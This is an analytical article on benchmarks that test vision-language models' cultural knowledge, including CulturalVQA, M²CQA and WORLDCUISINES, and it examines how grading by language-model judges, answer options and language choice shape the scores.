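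A model can also mention a real custom in the wrong situation. Another CulturalBench question concerns taarof, an Iranian form of politeness in which a host may repeatedly offer food without meaning it. Recognising this definition is easier than advising a guest whether to accept a particular offer, because the right advice depends on who is speaking and how well they know each other.

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, graded open-ended answers on accuracy, cultural detail, language and fit to the situation. For most models, the answers already lacked accuracy and cultural detail in English, and switching to Igbo did not make these problems significantly worse. The switch mainly reduced the quality of the language and how well the answers suited the situation. A multiple-choice test in English would miss this decline because the model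 doesn't write an answer whose language or fit could be graded.

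## CulturalVQA and its short written answers graded by a language model

Unlike CulturalBench, CulturalVQA uses photographs and has models answer in their own words. Awal and colleagues showed each model a picture of, for example, a dish, a garment or a ceremony, asked one question about it, and told the model to answer in one to three words. Grading such answers takes judgement. One question asks what an Ethiopian woman is using to prepare coffee, and the reference answer is "jebena", the local name for the pot. If a model answers "coffee pot", the grader has to decide whether that is good enough.

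### How people wrote the questions and answers

The benchmark has 2,378 questions about 2,328 images from Brazil, Canada, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Iran, Nigeria, Rwanda, Turkey and the United States. Food accounts for 37.3% of the questions, traditions for 26.1% and rituals for 18%. Clothing and drink make up most of the rest.

The researchers first had GPT-4 write the questions. On that early version, GPT-4 scored above 90% for countries such as India, Germany and Poland, and the researchers found that the questions required only a rough look at the picture. They then turned to human annotators and worked as follows:

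1. The researchers took images from web pages linked to CANDLE, a collection of 1.1 million statements about cultures. A program removed images that were too small or did not seem culturally relevant.
2. Annotators looked at images from their own country and skipped those that were irrelevant or unfamiliar. This removed another 19.64%.
3. For each remaining image, an annotator wrote a question that people from the culture would find easy and outsiders could not answer. It had to require the image and have a single correct answer.
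4. Annotators from the same country wrote between one and five answers to each question. They used local names for local things ("naan", not "bread") and English for universal ones, and gave their best guess when unsure.

CulturalVQA contains 7,206 answers, averaging 1.73 words each. Each country's answers came from 4 to 11 annotators, all of them natives or residents of at least 18 years. Ethiopia, Iran and Turkey had only four annotators each.

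Some of the published questions break the rules. "Who recorded the famous American song 'American Pie'?" can be answered without the image. "Do you drink or eat the dish depicted in the image?" has only two likely answers, so it is closed-ended in practice.

Awal and colleagues rejected multiple choice because the difficulty of the options can influence the score. They consider open-ended answers a more faithful test of what a model can do. Their format removes the influence of the options but makes the score depend on the grader.

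### How LAVE grades an answer

The grader is a language-model judge that uses a method called LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation). Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, developed it for general questions about images. Their version has five steps:

1. A program collects the question, the reference answers and the model's answer. It leaves out the image.
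2. It drops any reference answer that people gave less than a quarter as often as the most common one.
3. It adds instructions and eight examples of graded answers.
4. The judge explains its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 3. The middle rating is for incomplete answers and ambiguous questions.
5. The program converts the rating r into a score, (r − 1) ÷ 2, which is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Awal and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and told it to act as an expert cultural anthropologist. They also reduced the scale to two ratings, one for correct and precise answers and one for incorrect, irrelevant or imprecise ones. "Coffee pot" should therefore get no credit if the judge rates it imprecise, even though it is true. The second step would make no difference in CulturalVQA. Each question has at most five answers, so none can be less than a quarter as common as the most common one.

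The argument for using a language model as a judge is that word matching rejects too many good answers. Mañas and colleagues had people rate about 22,100 answers from older models. In 16% of cases, at least four of five people accepted an answer that matched at most one of the references. For example, when asked which country's flag was shown, one model answered "american", which did not match "usa". With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for word matching.

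LAVE's advantage was smaller for the weaker models, which gave more wrong answers. Word matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, while a language-model judge sometimes accepts them. One model answered "sink" when asked what kind of sink was in a picture, and GPT-3.5 marked it correct.

### Agreement between the judge and people

On CulturalVQA, the judge agreed with people on 79% of GPT-4o's answers, 73% of Gemini's and 76% of those from InternVL, an open model. These figures probably come only from questions about India, because the paper describes an India-only human evaluation of the same three models. If so, they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 grades answers about Rwanda.

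Some of this agreement would occur by chance. GPT-4o scored about 70% on the Indian questions. If the judge and the human raters each accepted 70% of the answers at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agreement of 79% is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The human raters in India used five categories: completely correct, correct but not culturally specific, correct but not precise, correct but neither culturally specific nor precise, and completely incorrect. They tended to rate answers more favourably than LAVE did. The share they called completely correct was close to LAVE's score, which suggests that LAVE mostly applies the strict standard in its instructions. However, the similar shares don't show that LAVE and the raters accepted the same answers.

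### Does a model need the image?

Awal and colleagues gave a language model the questions without the images. In a second test they also named the country, and in a third they supplied the names of things that Google Lens, an image search tool, had found in the picture. The language model alone got about 20 to 30% of the questions right. GPT-4 did best when it saw the image.

That blind baseline is high for an open-ended format. Some questions contain strong hints. For example, one asks for the popular Brazilian festival in a photo, and "Carnival" is a good guess without seeing the photo.

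Naming the country is a useful control because a photograph often reveals where it was taken. A model that recognises Turkey from the background could guess a typical Turkish drink without identifying what is in the glass. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) added flags, landmarks or both to pictures of 243 cultural items from 57 countries, and all 14 models tested became worse at identifying the items. A correct answer on CulturalVQA may therefore come partly from the surroundings.

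### The results of 2024

In the original paper, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 61.36%. Its scores by country ranged from 43.27% for Nigeria to 76.44% for Brazil. InternVL, the best open model, averaged 46.18%.

The published percentages are also enough to calculate how many questions most countries have. The table gives this number for eight countries, along with the margin of error for GPT-4o's score on each, which is the range the score would fall within 19 times out of 20 if only the choice of questions varied.

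| Country | Questions | GPT-4o | Margin, in points | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39 | 61.5% | ±15 | 48.7% |
| Ethiopia | 94 | 56.4% | ±10 | 26.6% |
| Iran | 115 | 57.4% | ±9 | 30.4% |
| Rwanda | 181 | 46.4% | ±7 | 28.7% |
| Turkey | 237 | 59.9% | ±6 | 41.4% |
| United States | 325 | 66.8% | ±5 | 71.4% |
| Nigeria | 342 | 43.3% | ±5 | 33.9% |
| India | 442 | 69.7% | ±4 | 53.9% |

GPT-4o outscored InternVL, an open model, by almost 30 points on the questions about Ethiopia and 27 on those about Iran, but InternVL did better on the American questions. The average therefore doesn't show where InternVL was weak.

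Many of the differences between countries are too small to interpret. GPT-4o scored eight points lower for Germany than for India, but with only 39 German questions the difference could easily be chance. The same applies to an experiment that added one worked example from each country to the prompt. GPT-4o improved by 3 to 8 points for Germany, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and improved little or got worse for several other countries. For Germany, 3 to 8 points is one to three questions.

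### How the judge's errors affect comparisons between countries

The margins in the table do not include mistakes in grading. Let p be the share of answers that people would accept, f the share of those that the judge wrongly rejects, and a the share of bad answers that it wrongly accepts. Then:

- measured score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a
- disagreement with people = pf + (1 − p)a

The published 79% agreement for GPT-4o leaves 21% disagreement, but the score also depends on how that 21% divides between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. Suppose people would accept 60% of a model's answers in each of two countries, and the judge disagrees with them on 21% of answers in both.

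| | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 14% of all answers | 7% of all answers | 53% |
| Country B | 7% of all answers | 14% of all answers | 67% |

The judge would create a 14-point gap between two countries where the model did equally well. More questions would not remove it, because the gap comes from a consistent difference in grading.

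Grading errors can also make a real gap between countries look smaller. If the judge rejected 21% of good answers and accepted 21% of bad ones in every country, each gap would shrink to 58% of its true size, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 11.6 points.

The judge's errors probably vary by country. When the model's answer differs from the references, the judge needs cultural knowledge to tell whether they mean the same thing. For example, GPT-4o mistook a *naghali*, a traditional Iranian storyteller, for a dervish, and grading that answer requires knowledge of the difference. A language model probably has less of this knowledge for Rwanda than for Canada.

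Even so, grading errors are unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between Brazil and Nigeria. With 21% disagreement in both countries, they could do so only if about nine in ten errors were too generous in Brazil and nine in ten too strict in Nigeria. But a slight change in grading could reverse the 3.5-point difference between Ethiopia and Turkey.

Some apparent errors may also come from the references. When asked what kind of glass Turkish people use for the drink in a picture, GPT-4o answered "tulip glass", while the human answer was "slim-waisted glass". Awal and colleagues list this as a failure because a tulip glass is a type of beer glass. But English speakers often describe Turkish tea glasses as tulip-shaped, so the model's answer may refer to the right glass. It is too short to tell.

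### A country is not a culture

CulturalVQA estimates human performance from the 1,455 questions with at least three human answers. Each answer was graded against the others with LAVE, and the results were averaged. Country scores ranged from about 55% to 85%. Rwanda was lowest at 56.05%, followed by Nigeria at 61.76%, and Iran was among the highest at over 80%.

These scores measure how often people agree, which is not exactly how much they know. For one Nigerian question, about the local name of an item that people in the picture are beating, the three answers were *ìlù*, *igba* and "drums". The first is a drum in Yoruba culture and the second a drum in Igbo culture, so both answerers could be right without matching. The disagreement shows that Nigeria contains several cultures, though the benchmark treats it as one.

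Disagreement can have other causes. One question about Rwanda is which part of the country grows more of the crops in the picture, and people gave three answers: Gisagara, Gicumbi and Nyamagabe. This disagreement seems more likely to come from a question that local people cannot easily answer than from differences between subcultures. The instruction to guess when unsure makes scattered answers more likely. Asking answerers for their language and home region would help separate the two causes, as would using the confidence ratings they gave with each answer.

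How the benchmark uses these answers can make a question harder or easier for a model. If the only reference is *ìlù*, a model that answers *igba* will probably lose a point. If the references include all three Rwandan places, the judge may accept any of them, even one that most of the people questioned would reject.

Comparing models with human agreement also changes which countries they appear to do worst on. GPT-4o scored about 10 points below the human figure for Rwanda, about 18 below for Nigeria and more than 20 below for Iran, even though its raw score was higher for Iran than for Rwanda. The comparison is approximate because the human figures cover only some of the questions.

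Human and model scores had a correlation of 0.75 across countries, so some of the low scores for Nigeria and Rwanda probably reflect questions without one agreed answer. But models trailed people in every country, by less than 7 points for Canada and the United States and by more than 10 for Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia. Ambiguous questions alone do not explain this pattern, since Iranians agreed with each other more than people in most other countries did.

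### Is clothing easy or hard?

The CulturalVQA paper contradicts itself about which subjects are easier for models. Its abstract says that models do better on clothing, rituals and traditions than on food and drink. But its discussion of the results by subject shows that clothing was hard for GPT-4o, which scored about 53% on it and above 60% on rituals, its best subject. The abstract's claim may come from InternVL's results, since an appendix says that clothing was that model's best subject.

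The questions seem about equally hard for all five subjects, since human scores ranged only from 71.1% to 74.5%. The amount of training data did not explain InternVL's results either. In a sample of 1.3 million items from one of its training sets, food had by far the most matches with the benchmark's answers, yet food was InternVL's second-worst subject.

GPT-4o's strength in rituals is uneven. It scored 86.8% on questions about celebrations but only 58.9% on those about beliefs and customs. One celebration question asks for the holiday season in which the pictured items are popular, and the answer is Christmas. A model can answer many such questions by naming a famous holiday, without knowing what people do on it or why.

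In the clothing category, GPT-4o scored 77.3% on questions about where people wear a garment, 60.2% on questions about its name, and 40.0% on questions about associated customs. Some categories had few questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the model was better at identifying clothes and where people wear them than at explaining the customs around them.

### Newer models

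CulturalVQA's reference answers are not public. This makes it harder for models to learn them in training, but also harder for other teams to test new models. Most evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026 therefore comes from other benchmarks.

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar et al., 2025) reports accuracies of up to 93.88% on a test with a part labelled "CulturalVQA", but these scores do not show an improvement on GPT-4o's 61% on CulturalVQA itself. That part takes only its images from CulturalVQA. Its questions are new, written with the help of GPT-4.1, and ask what the people in the pictures feel, believe or intend. Models choose their answers from a list. Al Nazi and colleagues warn that models may tend to choose options that describe people positively, which would raise their scores even if they did not understand the pictures.

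Results for current models differ widely between two other benchmarks. In *JAMMEval* (2026), a corrected collection of Japanese benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90% on all seven tasks, including those on Japanese culture. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tested 18 models on culturally specific questions about images, the best were Gemini 2.5 Pro (48.5%) and GPT-5 (48.0%). A system with web search reached 44.3%, and a model specialised in Korean only 15.6%.

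Gemini 3 Pro is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the type of question probably matters as well. *What Users Leave Unsaid* uses the kind of questions people ask in practice, which often leave out information that a model needs, whereas CulturalVQA's annotators had to avoid vague questions. A high score on CulturalVQA therefore does not guarantee good answers to users who write "what is this for?" under a photograph.

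The short-answer format still seems demanding. On *IndicVisionBench* (2025), a benchmark of Indian culture, models did best on true/false and multiple-choice questions and also did well on long answers, but they did worse on short ones. One possible reason is that a long answer can earn credit for several correct points, while a short one depends on a single fact. However, each format was tested with different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

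*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between regions, using a much larger benchmark with questions written by GPT-4o. The study tested 16 models on concepts from 188 countries and regions. The models did best on the Americas, followed by Europe and Oceania, and worst on Asia and Africa. Because the study used a different method from CulturalVQA, its results support the conclusion that the models of that time had learned less about African cultures. They do not show how large the gap is for the strongest models of late 2026.

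### What one to three words can reveal

One Nigerian picture shows coral beads, and the question asks what they are a sign of. The human answer is "royalty", but GPT-4o answered "coral beads".

So the model had recognised the object but had not given its meaning. Options such as "royalty", "mourning" and "marriage" would have indicated what kind of answer was needed, and a lucky guess could have hidden the failure that the open format exposed.

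But the answer does not prove that GPT-4o lacked knowledge of the meaning. The prompt asked for a precise, culturally specific response and gave two names as examples, "sushi" instead of "food" and "Diwali" instead of "festival". The model may have followed these examples and supplied a name where the question asked for a meaning. A tester could check by then asking "What do coral beads signify in Nigeria?" without the image. If the model answered "royalty", it had the knowledge but did not use it in its first answer.

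A model could correctly answer "royalty" just because it saw a richly dressed man, without recognising the beads or knowing which Nigerian peoples wear them. The one-word answer also doesn't show whether the model knows who may wear the beads or on what occasions.

Grading an answer about what something means is also harder than grading one that names it. Awal and colleagues give "royalty" as the human answer, but they write in their discussion that the beads symbolise wealth and heritage. A model that answered "wealth" would have agreed with the discussion and might still have been marked wrong.

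Liu and colleagues separate these abilities by asking several questions about the same concept. The model has to identify the concept, answer a question about its background without being given its name, and choose a suitable response to a described situation. Models did better on the situations than on identification. However, the description of a situation contains clues of its own and the model chooses from options, so this result does not necessarily mean that models understand customs better than they recognise objects. Linked questions with short written answers would remove the options and show whether a model that can name the beads also knows what they mean.

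## M²CQA and false but culturally plausible statements about images

Each M²CQA item has three statements about the same photograph, one true and two false. Mousi and colleagues built the benchmark to detect models that accept both a correct cultural interpretation of a scene and a wrong one. In the item with the khanjar photograph from the first section, one false statement is about a hunting knife, and the other calls the weapon a ceremonial sword for traditional dances.

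### From image search to true and false statements

The benchmark covers 17 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers built it in five steps:

1. They searched Google for freely licensed images from each country, in 12 categories such as food, clothing and religion, then screened the results by hand and removed duplicates.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question about each image, with one right option and two plausible wrong ones.
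3. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question without the image. If both were right, the researchers dropped the question.
4. GPT-4.1 rewrote the three options as three statements.
5. The researchers' own translation system, Fanar Shaheen, put the questions into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and news. GPT-4.1 translated them into Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. The researchers then made statements from these translations in the same way.

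The result is 9,990 items in four language varieties. As in CulturalBench's true/false version, the model sees one statement at a time.

The false statements typically put a landmark in the wrong country, swap one dish or garment for another, or confuse two celebrations. For example, one photograph shows a lantern in a street during Ramadan, and another shows a similar lantern in the snow among Christmas decorations. The statement that the lantern represents Ramadan is true of the first and false of the second, so the two items work as a control pair.

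The filter in the third step is fairly weak because it keeps any question that only one of the two models could answer without the image. Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, whereas CulturalVQA relied on people from each country. The confusions in the false statements may therefore differ from those that an Omani or a Moroccan would think of.

### The counterfactual hallucination rate

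Mousi and colleagues call the false statements counterfactuals. Their main measure, the counterfactual hallucination rate, is the share of items with the true statement accepted on which the model also accepts at least one false statement. If T is the share of items on which the model accepts the true statement, and A is the share on which it gets all three statements right, then:

rate = (T − A) ÷ T, and so A = T × (1 − rate)

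Google's Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic, and in 30% of those cases it also accepted at least one of the item's false statements. It therefore got all three statements right on about 65% of the items (0.93 × 0.70). AIN, a model with extra training in Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialect, but in 79% of those cases it also accepted at least one false statement, so it got all three right on only about 20% of the items (0.97 × 0.21).

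The hallucination rate covers only items where the model accepted the true statement. This is meant to exclude gaps in knowledge, but acceptance is weak evidence of knowledge if the model accepts most statements. Such a model may agree that a weapon is a khanjar without knowing what a khanjar is. In dialect, AIN rejected only 38% of the false statements and answered "true" to about 74% of all statements, although only a third were true. Answering by coin toss would give a hallucination rate of 75%, slightly better than AIN's.

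The rate also looks high partly because each item has two false statements. Gemma rejected 81% of the false statements in Modern Standard Arabic. If its errors were independent, it would reject both statements in 66% of items, giving a rate of 34%, close to the measured 30%. Mousi and colleagues also tried the measure with one false statement per image. They report that the rates changed but the comparisons between models, languages and prompts stayed much the same.

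A model can get a low rate by rejecting nearly every statement. If a model ignores the image and answers "true" at random with probability t, its rate is 1 − (1 − t)². At t = 5%, the rate is just under 10%, about the same as that of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model in the study, in English, but the random model accepts only one true statement in 20. For a model that always answers "false", the rate is undefined because T is zero.

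For this reason, the M²CQA paper plots each model's accuracy on true statements against its hallucination rate. A model that recognises the scene and rejects false statements about it has high accuracy and a low hallucination rate. Low values on both suggest that the model rejects too many statements, and high values on both suggest that it accepts too many. A model with low accuracy and a high hallucination rate often rejects true statements and accepts false ones.

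### English, formal Arabic and dialect

The table shows the results, in percent, when the model answers only "true" or "false". The shares with all three right are calculated from the published figures using the formula above. The dialect columns average the results for Egyptian and Levantine Arabic.

| Model | Rate, English | Rate, formal Arabic | Rate, dialect | All right, English | All right, formal Arabic | All right, dialect |
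|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10 | 14 | 17 | 84 | 76 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19 | 30 | 32 | 76 | 65 | 63 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12 | 14 | 15 | 83 | 64 | 60 |
| AIN | 14 | 55 | 79 | 80 | 43 | 20 |

Every model had its lowest rate in English and its highest in dialect. Fanar-Oryx had the lowest rate in dialect, but it accepted only 71% of the true statements there, down from 94% in English, and it got all three right less often than Gemma, whose rate was twice as high.

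Fanar-Oryx and AIN are versions of Qwen further trained on Arabic language and culture. They performed about equally well in English, but in dialect Fanar-Oryx began to reject true statements and AIN began to accept false ones. Much of the language effect therefore seems to be a growing tendency to give one answer. If so, a high rate in dialect doesn't necessarily mean that the model interprets the picture less accurately or relies more on stereotypes.

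Models may also misunderstand the words. *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which describes a related collection of images and questions, lists misread dialect terms and weaker transfer from English among the typical failures. Poor translation is another possible cause, though raters who checked 100 translated questions in each variety gave average scores between 4.36 and 4.66 out of 5. Mousi and colleagues describe the link between language and hallucination as a correlation.

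Larger models generally had lower rates, especially in Arabic. The Qwen3-VL family improved steadily from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, while Gemma-3 improved up to its middle size of 12 billion and then levelled off. More parameters therefore do not guarantee an improvement, and neither does more regional data, since AIN had the highest rates in the study despite its extra Arabic training.

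### Answering first and reasoning first

The researchers also tried two longer prompts. One asked the model to answer and then give its evidence, and the other asked it to set out its reasoning before answering. The table shows the results for formal Arabic as percentages.

| Model | Rate, answer only | Rate, answer first | Rate, reasoning first | All right, answer only | All right, answer first | All right, reasoning first |
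|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14 | 11 | 15 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30 | 27 | 23 | 65 | 67 | 69 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 14 | 11 | 34 | 64 | 57 | 51 |
| AIN | 55 | 35 | 66 | 43 | 60 | 24 |

Answering first lowered the rate in every case except Fanar-Oryx in English, where it stayed at 12%. Mousi and colleagues suggest that having to give evidence makes the model base its answer on the image. But the model writes the evidence after the answer, so only the request for evidence, which comes before the answer, can affect it.

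That request seems mainly to make models more cautious. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language, they accepted fewer false statements and fewer true ones. Caution helped AIN, which had been accepting too many statements. Qwen3-VL-32B got all three statements right no more often than before, and Fanar-Oryx did so less often.

Reasoning first usually raised the rate compared with answering first. Gemma's rate, however, was lowest with reasoning first in English, formal Arabic and dialect, although the abstract describes the effect as consistent. In dialect, AIN's rate was 63% with reasoning first, lower than the 79% with the bare answer but higher than the 43% with answering first.

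To explain the increase, the researchers describe a photograph of chicken biryani with star anise on top. The true statement combines the claims that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and that the picture shows it. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted the statement when it answered before reasoning. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise but rejected the statement on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian food.

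This example shows how reasoning can lead a model to answer a stricter question than the one asked, but it does not explain the higher rate, which counts false statements accepted after a true one. Here the model rejected a true statement. The paper's two other detailed examples, about a doll and some hanging lanterns, have the same problem. The model's objection to the star anise statement was also partly reasonable, since the picture cannot show what is common in a region's cooking.

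Scoring may account for some of the increase. The researchers count any reply that doesn't follow the required format as wrong, and a wrong reply to a false statement raises the rate just as accepting it would. A long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to break the format. When AIN reasoned before answering in formal Arabic, its accuracy fell on both kinds of statement, from 95% to 71% on true ones and from 60% to 54% on false ones. Format errors would produce this pattern. Publishing the share of replies that broke the format would show whether they contributed to the increase.

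The size of the effect is also uncertain for Fanar-Oryx. In formal Arabic, its rate in the main results is 14% with the bare answer and 11% with the answer first, a difference of about 3 points, but the paper's table of significance tests gives the difference as almost 50 points.

### How often people agreed on the right answer

Two people checked each item in a sample of about 15% of the benchmark, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed 99.6% of the time on whether a statement required the image, and 77.5% of the time on whether the image supported the statement. For the second question, Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

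The two people therefore disagreed on more than one statement in five. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three statements for about 46% of the items. The true figure is probably higher, because disagreements tend to cluster on difficult pictures. Still, the measure requires all three labels to be right, so it depends heavily on the statements that people find hardest to judge. The researchers attribute most disagreements to subtle visual differences and fine cultural distinctions, which M²CQA is meant to test.

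In English, the best models matched the answer key on 93 to 94% of statements, more often than two people matched each other. The models are unlikely to understand the pictures better than the checkers did. They may have matched the key more often because GPT-4.1, which wrote it, shares assumptions with them, or because the checkers followed a stricter rule. The checkers had to mark a statement incorrect if it relied on outside knowledge, which could include knowing the word "khanjar". Either way, a difference of two points between models, such as the English rates of 10% and 12%, is too small to interpret.

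### Picking one statement in ImageEval

ImageEval 2026, a competition for research teams, includes a task with the same structure, in which each item has one image, one true statement and two plausible false ones. The task's final test has 1,000 items from 18 countries, in English and formal Arabic. Teams submit a label for each statement. The official score, called contrastive instability, is 1 − (items with all three labels right ÷ items with at least one right).

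Because every item has exactly one true statement, a system can label the most likely statement true and the other two false. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* and showed that it fixes several of the scores in advance. For example, the system never accepts both the true statement and a false one, so its counterfactual hallucination rate is zero however often it picks wrongly. Every team on both leaderboards had a rate of zero.

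AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks*, describe Gemini 3.5 Flash as having eliminated counterfactual hallucination. Their prompt required one "true" and two "false" labels in each answer, so the counterfactual hallucination rate of zero shows that Gemini followed the format. It still labelled the wrong statement true in 4.1% of the English items and 4.7% of the Arabic ones. On the development data, the smaller Gemma-4-12B had counterfactual hallucination rates of 1.7% and 5.6%, so it sometimes labelled more than one statement true despite the instruction.

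A model can choose the right statement about an image while also accepting a false one. Pasa and colleagues had their model score each statement separately by the log-odds of "true" against "false", so a score above zero means the model leans towards "true". For a picture of rice and meat, the right answer, "Middle Eastern cuisine", scored 5.12 and "Indian cuisine" scored 4.62. ImageEval only required the model to prefer the right statement, but in M²CQA it would have accepted both and the item would have counted as a hallucination.

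| | M²CQA | ImageEval, when a system picks one |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Whether each statement is true | Which statement is likeliest |
| Effect of a bias towards "true" | Raises the rate | None |
| All three right by random guessing | 12.5% | 33% |
| Counterfactual hallucination rate | 0 to 100% | Always 0 |

Pasa and colleagues' system got 94.9% of the items right in English and 90.4% in Arabic. It got 44 items wrong in both languages, and in 34 of them it chose the same false statement both times. In one of these, it chose the statement that soldiers around a wounded person were fighting, when they were giving medical help. These repeated choices suggest that models are prone to some false readings whatever the language.

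Other errors came from translation. The system correctly identified a foot-washing ritual in English but chose "baptism" in Arabic, where the right answer had been translated as "strange religious rituals". The gap between languages ranged from 4.5 points for the system by Pasa and colleagues, who had tuned their prompts only in English, to 0.6 points for the one by AlDahoul and Zaki.

### From statements to free text

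Mousi and colleagues write that nobody knows how far their measure applies to captions, long answers or conversation. Pasa and colleagues similarly note that their method requires a guarantee that exactly one statement is true, which users' questions don't provide.

The measure has no obvious equivalent in free text. A model that calls the dagger a khanjar will seldom call it a hunting knife in the next sentence, even if it would accept both statements when asked separately. M²CQA could therefore overstate how often a model makes errors when it describes a picture in its own words. It could also miss errors, because a model may write a false claim that GPT-4.1 did not generate, such as the wrong country or occasion for the dagger. A tester could find out which happens more often by having models describe the M²CQA images and then asking people from the region to check every cultural claim.

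## The same questions with and without answer options

The most direct way to compare closed-ended and open-ended answers is to ask a model the same question about the same picture twice, once with a list of options and once without. When researchers do this with questions about food and customs, scores are often lower by half or more without the options. This may be because the model can no longer pick the right option by luck or use the options as hints, and because open-ended answers are graded more strictly.

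### Picking the name of a dish and writing it

*WORLDCUISINES* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on photographs of dishes from around the world, with questions in 30 languages and dialects. For a photograph of egg foo young, a Chinese omelette, the multiple-choice options are Hangtown fry, zucchini slice, chawanmushi, Rolex and egg foo young. When there are no options, the model has to write the name itself, and the researchers compare its answer with the dish's names in several languages.

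The table shows the results for six models, in percent. The last column is the score each model would get with options if it knew only the answers it could write without them and guessed at random on the rest. If o is the score without options and n is the number of options, this score is o + (1 − o) ÷ n.

| Model | With five options | Without options | Expected with random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
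| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 21.9 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7 | 16.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 74.2 | 12.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 59.9 | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| Pixtral 12B | 56.7 | 1.2 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 34.6 | 1.6 | 21.3 |

Random guessing can explain about 16 of the 67 points that GPT-4o lost and about 20 of the 33 that LLaVA-1.6 7B lost. A weak model's multiple-choice score therefore depends much more on luck than a strong model's.

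Models that scored higher with answer options also tended to score higher without them, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all 18 models. But there were large exceptions. With options, NVLM-D, a model with 72 billion parameters, scored 69.8% and the smallest Qwen2-VL model scored 41.7%. When they had to write the name, NVLM-D scored 4.7% and the small model scored 8.0%.

The format also changes which task looks harder. Winata and colleagues asked for each dish's name and where it comes from. GPT-4o did better on names (88.5%) than on places (66.5%) when it had options, but better on places (37.1%) than on names (21.9%) when it didn't. Country names are more common than the names of regional dishes and have fewer spellings, so a model can recall them more easily and a program can check them more reliably.

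Telling GPT-4o the country or cuisine raised its score on naming dishes by 3 points with options, from 88.5% to 91.6%, and by almost 16 points without them, from 21.9% to 37.5%. The two sets of questions use different samples of dishes, but the difference between these gains is too large to come from sampling alone. The options probably supply much of the same information as the country or cuisine, because a list of five dishes narrows down what the picture could show.

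When the question was in a language with few speakers online, scores fell more without answer options than with them. Winata and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble writing in these languages as well as gaps in their cultural knowledge, so some of the failures may have little to do with food.

### African languages and a judge instead of a word list

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with more flexible grading. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote roughly 7,500 questions and answers about images from 12 countries. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers models wrote without options.

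On the English questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% with four options and 38% without. Smaller open models scored 50% to 59% with options and 9% to 24% without. If Gemini had known 38% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored 53.5% with options, so guessing can explain at most 15.5 points of the 40-point difference.

In the African languages, some small open models got almost nothing right when they had to write their own answers. This failure was harder to see when the questions came with options. The two small Qwen models then scored about 31%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance, which might suggest a little knowledge.

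Native speakers also graded 50 answers per language in eight of the languages. Their grades confirmed the general pattern, but they rated Gemini's answers higher in the African languages than in English, whereas the automatic scores were about equal. The automatic judge may have been too strict in languages it handles less well.

### An "open-ended" test that still uses the options

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop that looks similar but has a different meaning. The benchmark has 10,374 questions about images from 30 countries, in local languages and in English. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 49.6% with four options and 30% in what the paper calls an open-ended setting.

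In that setting, the researchers left the options out of the prompt, calculated the probability the model assigned to the full text of each one, and counted the most probable as its answer. For a question about the city where a monument stands, they might compare the probabilities of "Jakarta", "Bandung", "Bali" and "Surabaya". Because the model did not write an answer, the score would not show whether it would have written "Yogyakarta" instead.

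The loss of lucky guesses cannot explain the drop of almost 20 points, because a random choice is still right 25% of the time in this test. A strict judge cannot explain it either, because the test didn't use a judge. Seeing the options together may have helped the model, or the probabilities may be a poor measure of its knowledge. Long answers, for example, tend to get lower probabilities than short ones unless the tester corrects for length. CVQA's drop is therefore weak evidence about open-ended answers, though its questions could be used in a better test, since annotators were told to make each one answerable without the options.

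### What people can do with half the knowledge

Answer options also help people. *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) introduced K-Viscuit, a multiple-choice benchmark of 657 questions about Korean culture. GPT-4-Turbo drafted most of the questions, and Korean speakers checked them. On a sample of 50 questions, 20 Koreans averaged 80.2% and 14 people from other countries averaged 47.0%.

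The second group scored almost twice the 25% expected from guessing. Some may have known the answers, but others could have ruled out options that looked wrong for the picture and guessed among the rest, without being able to name the object.

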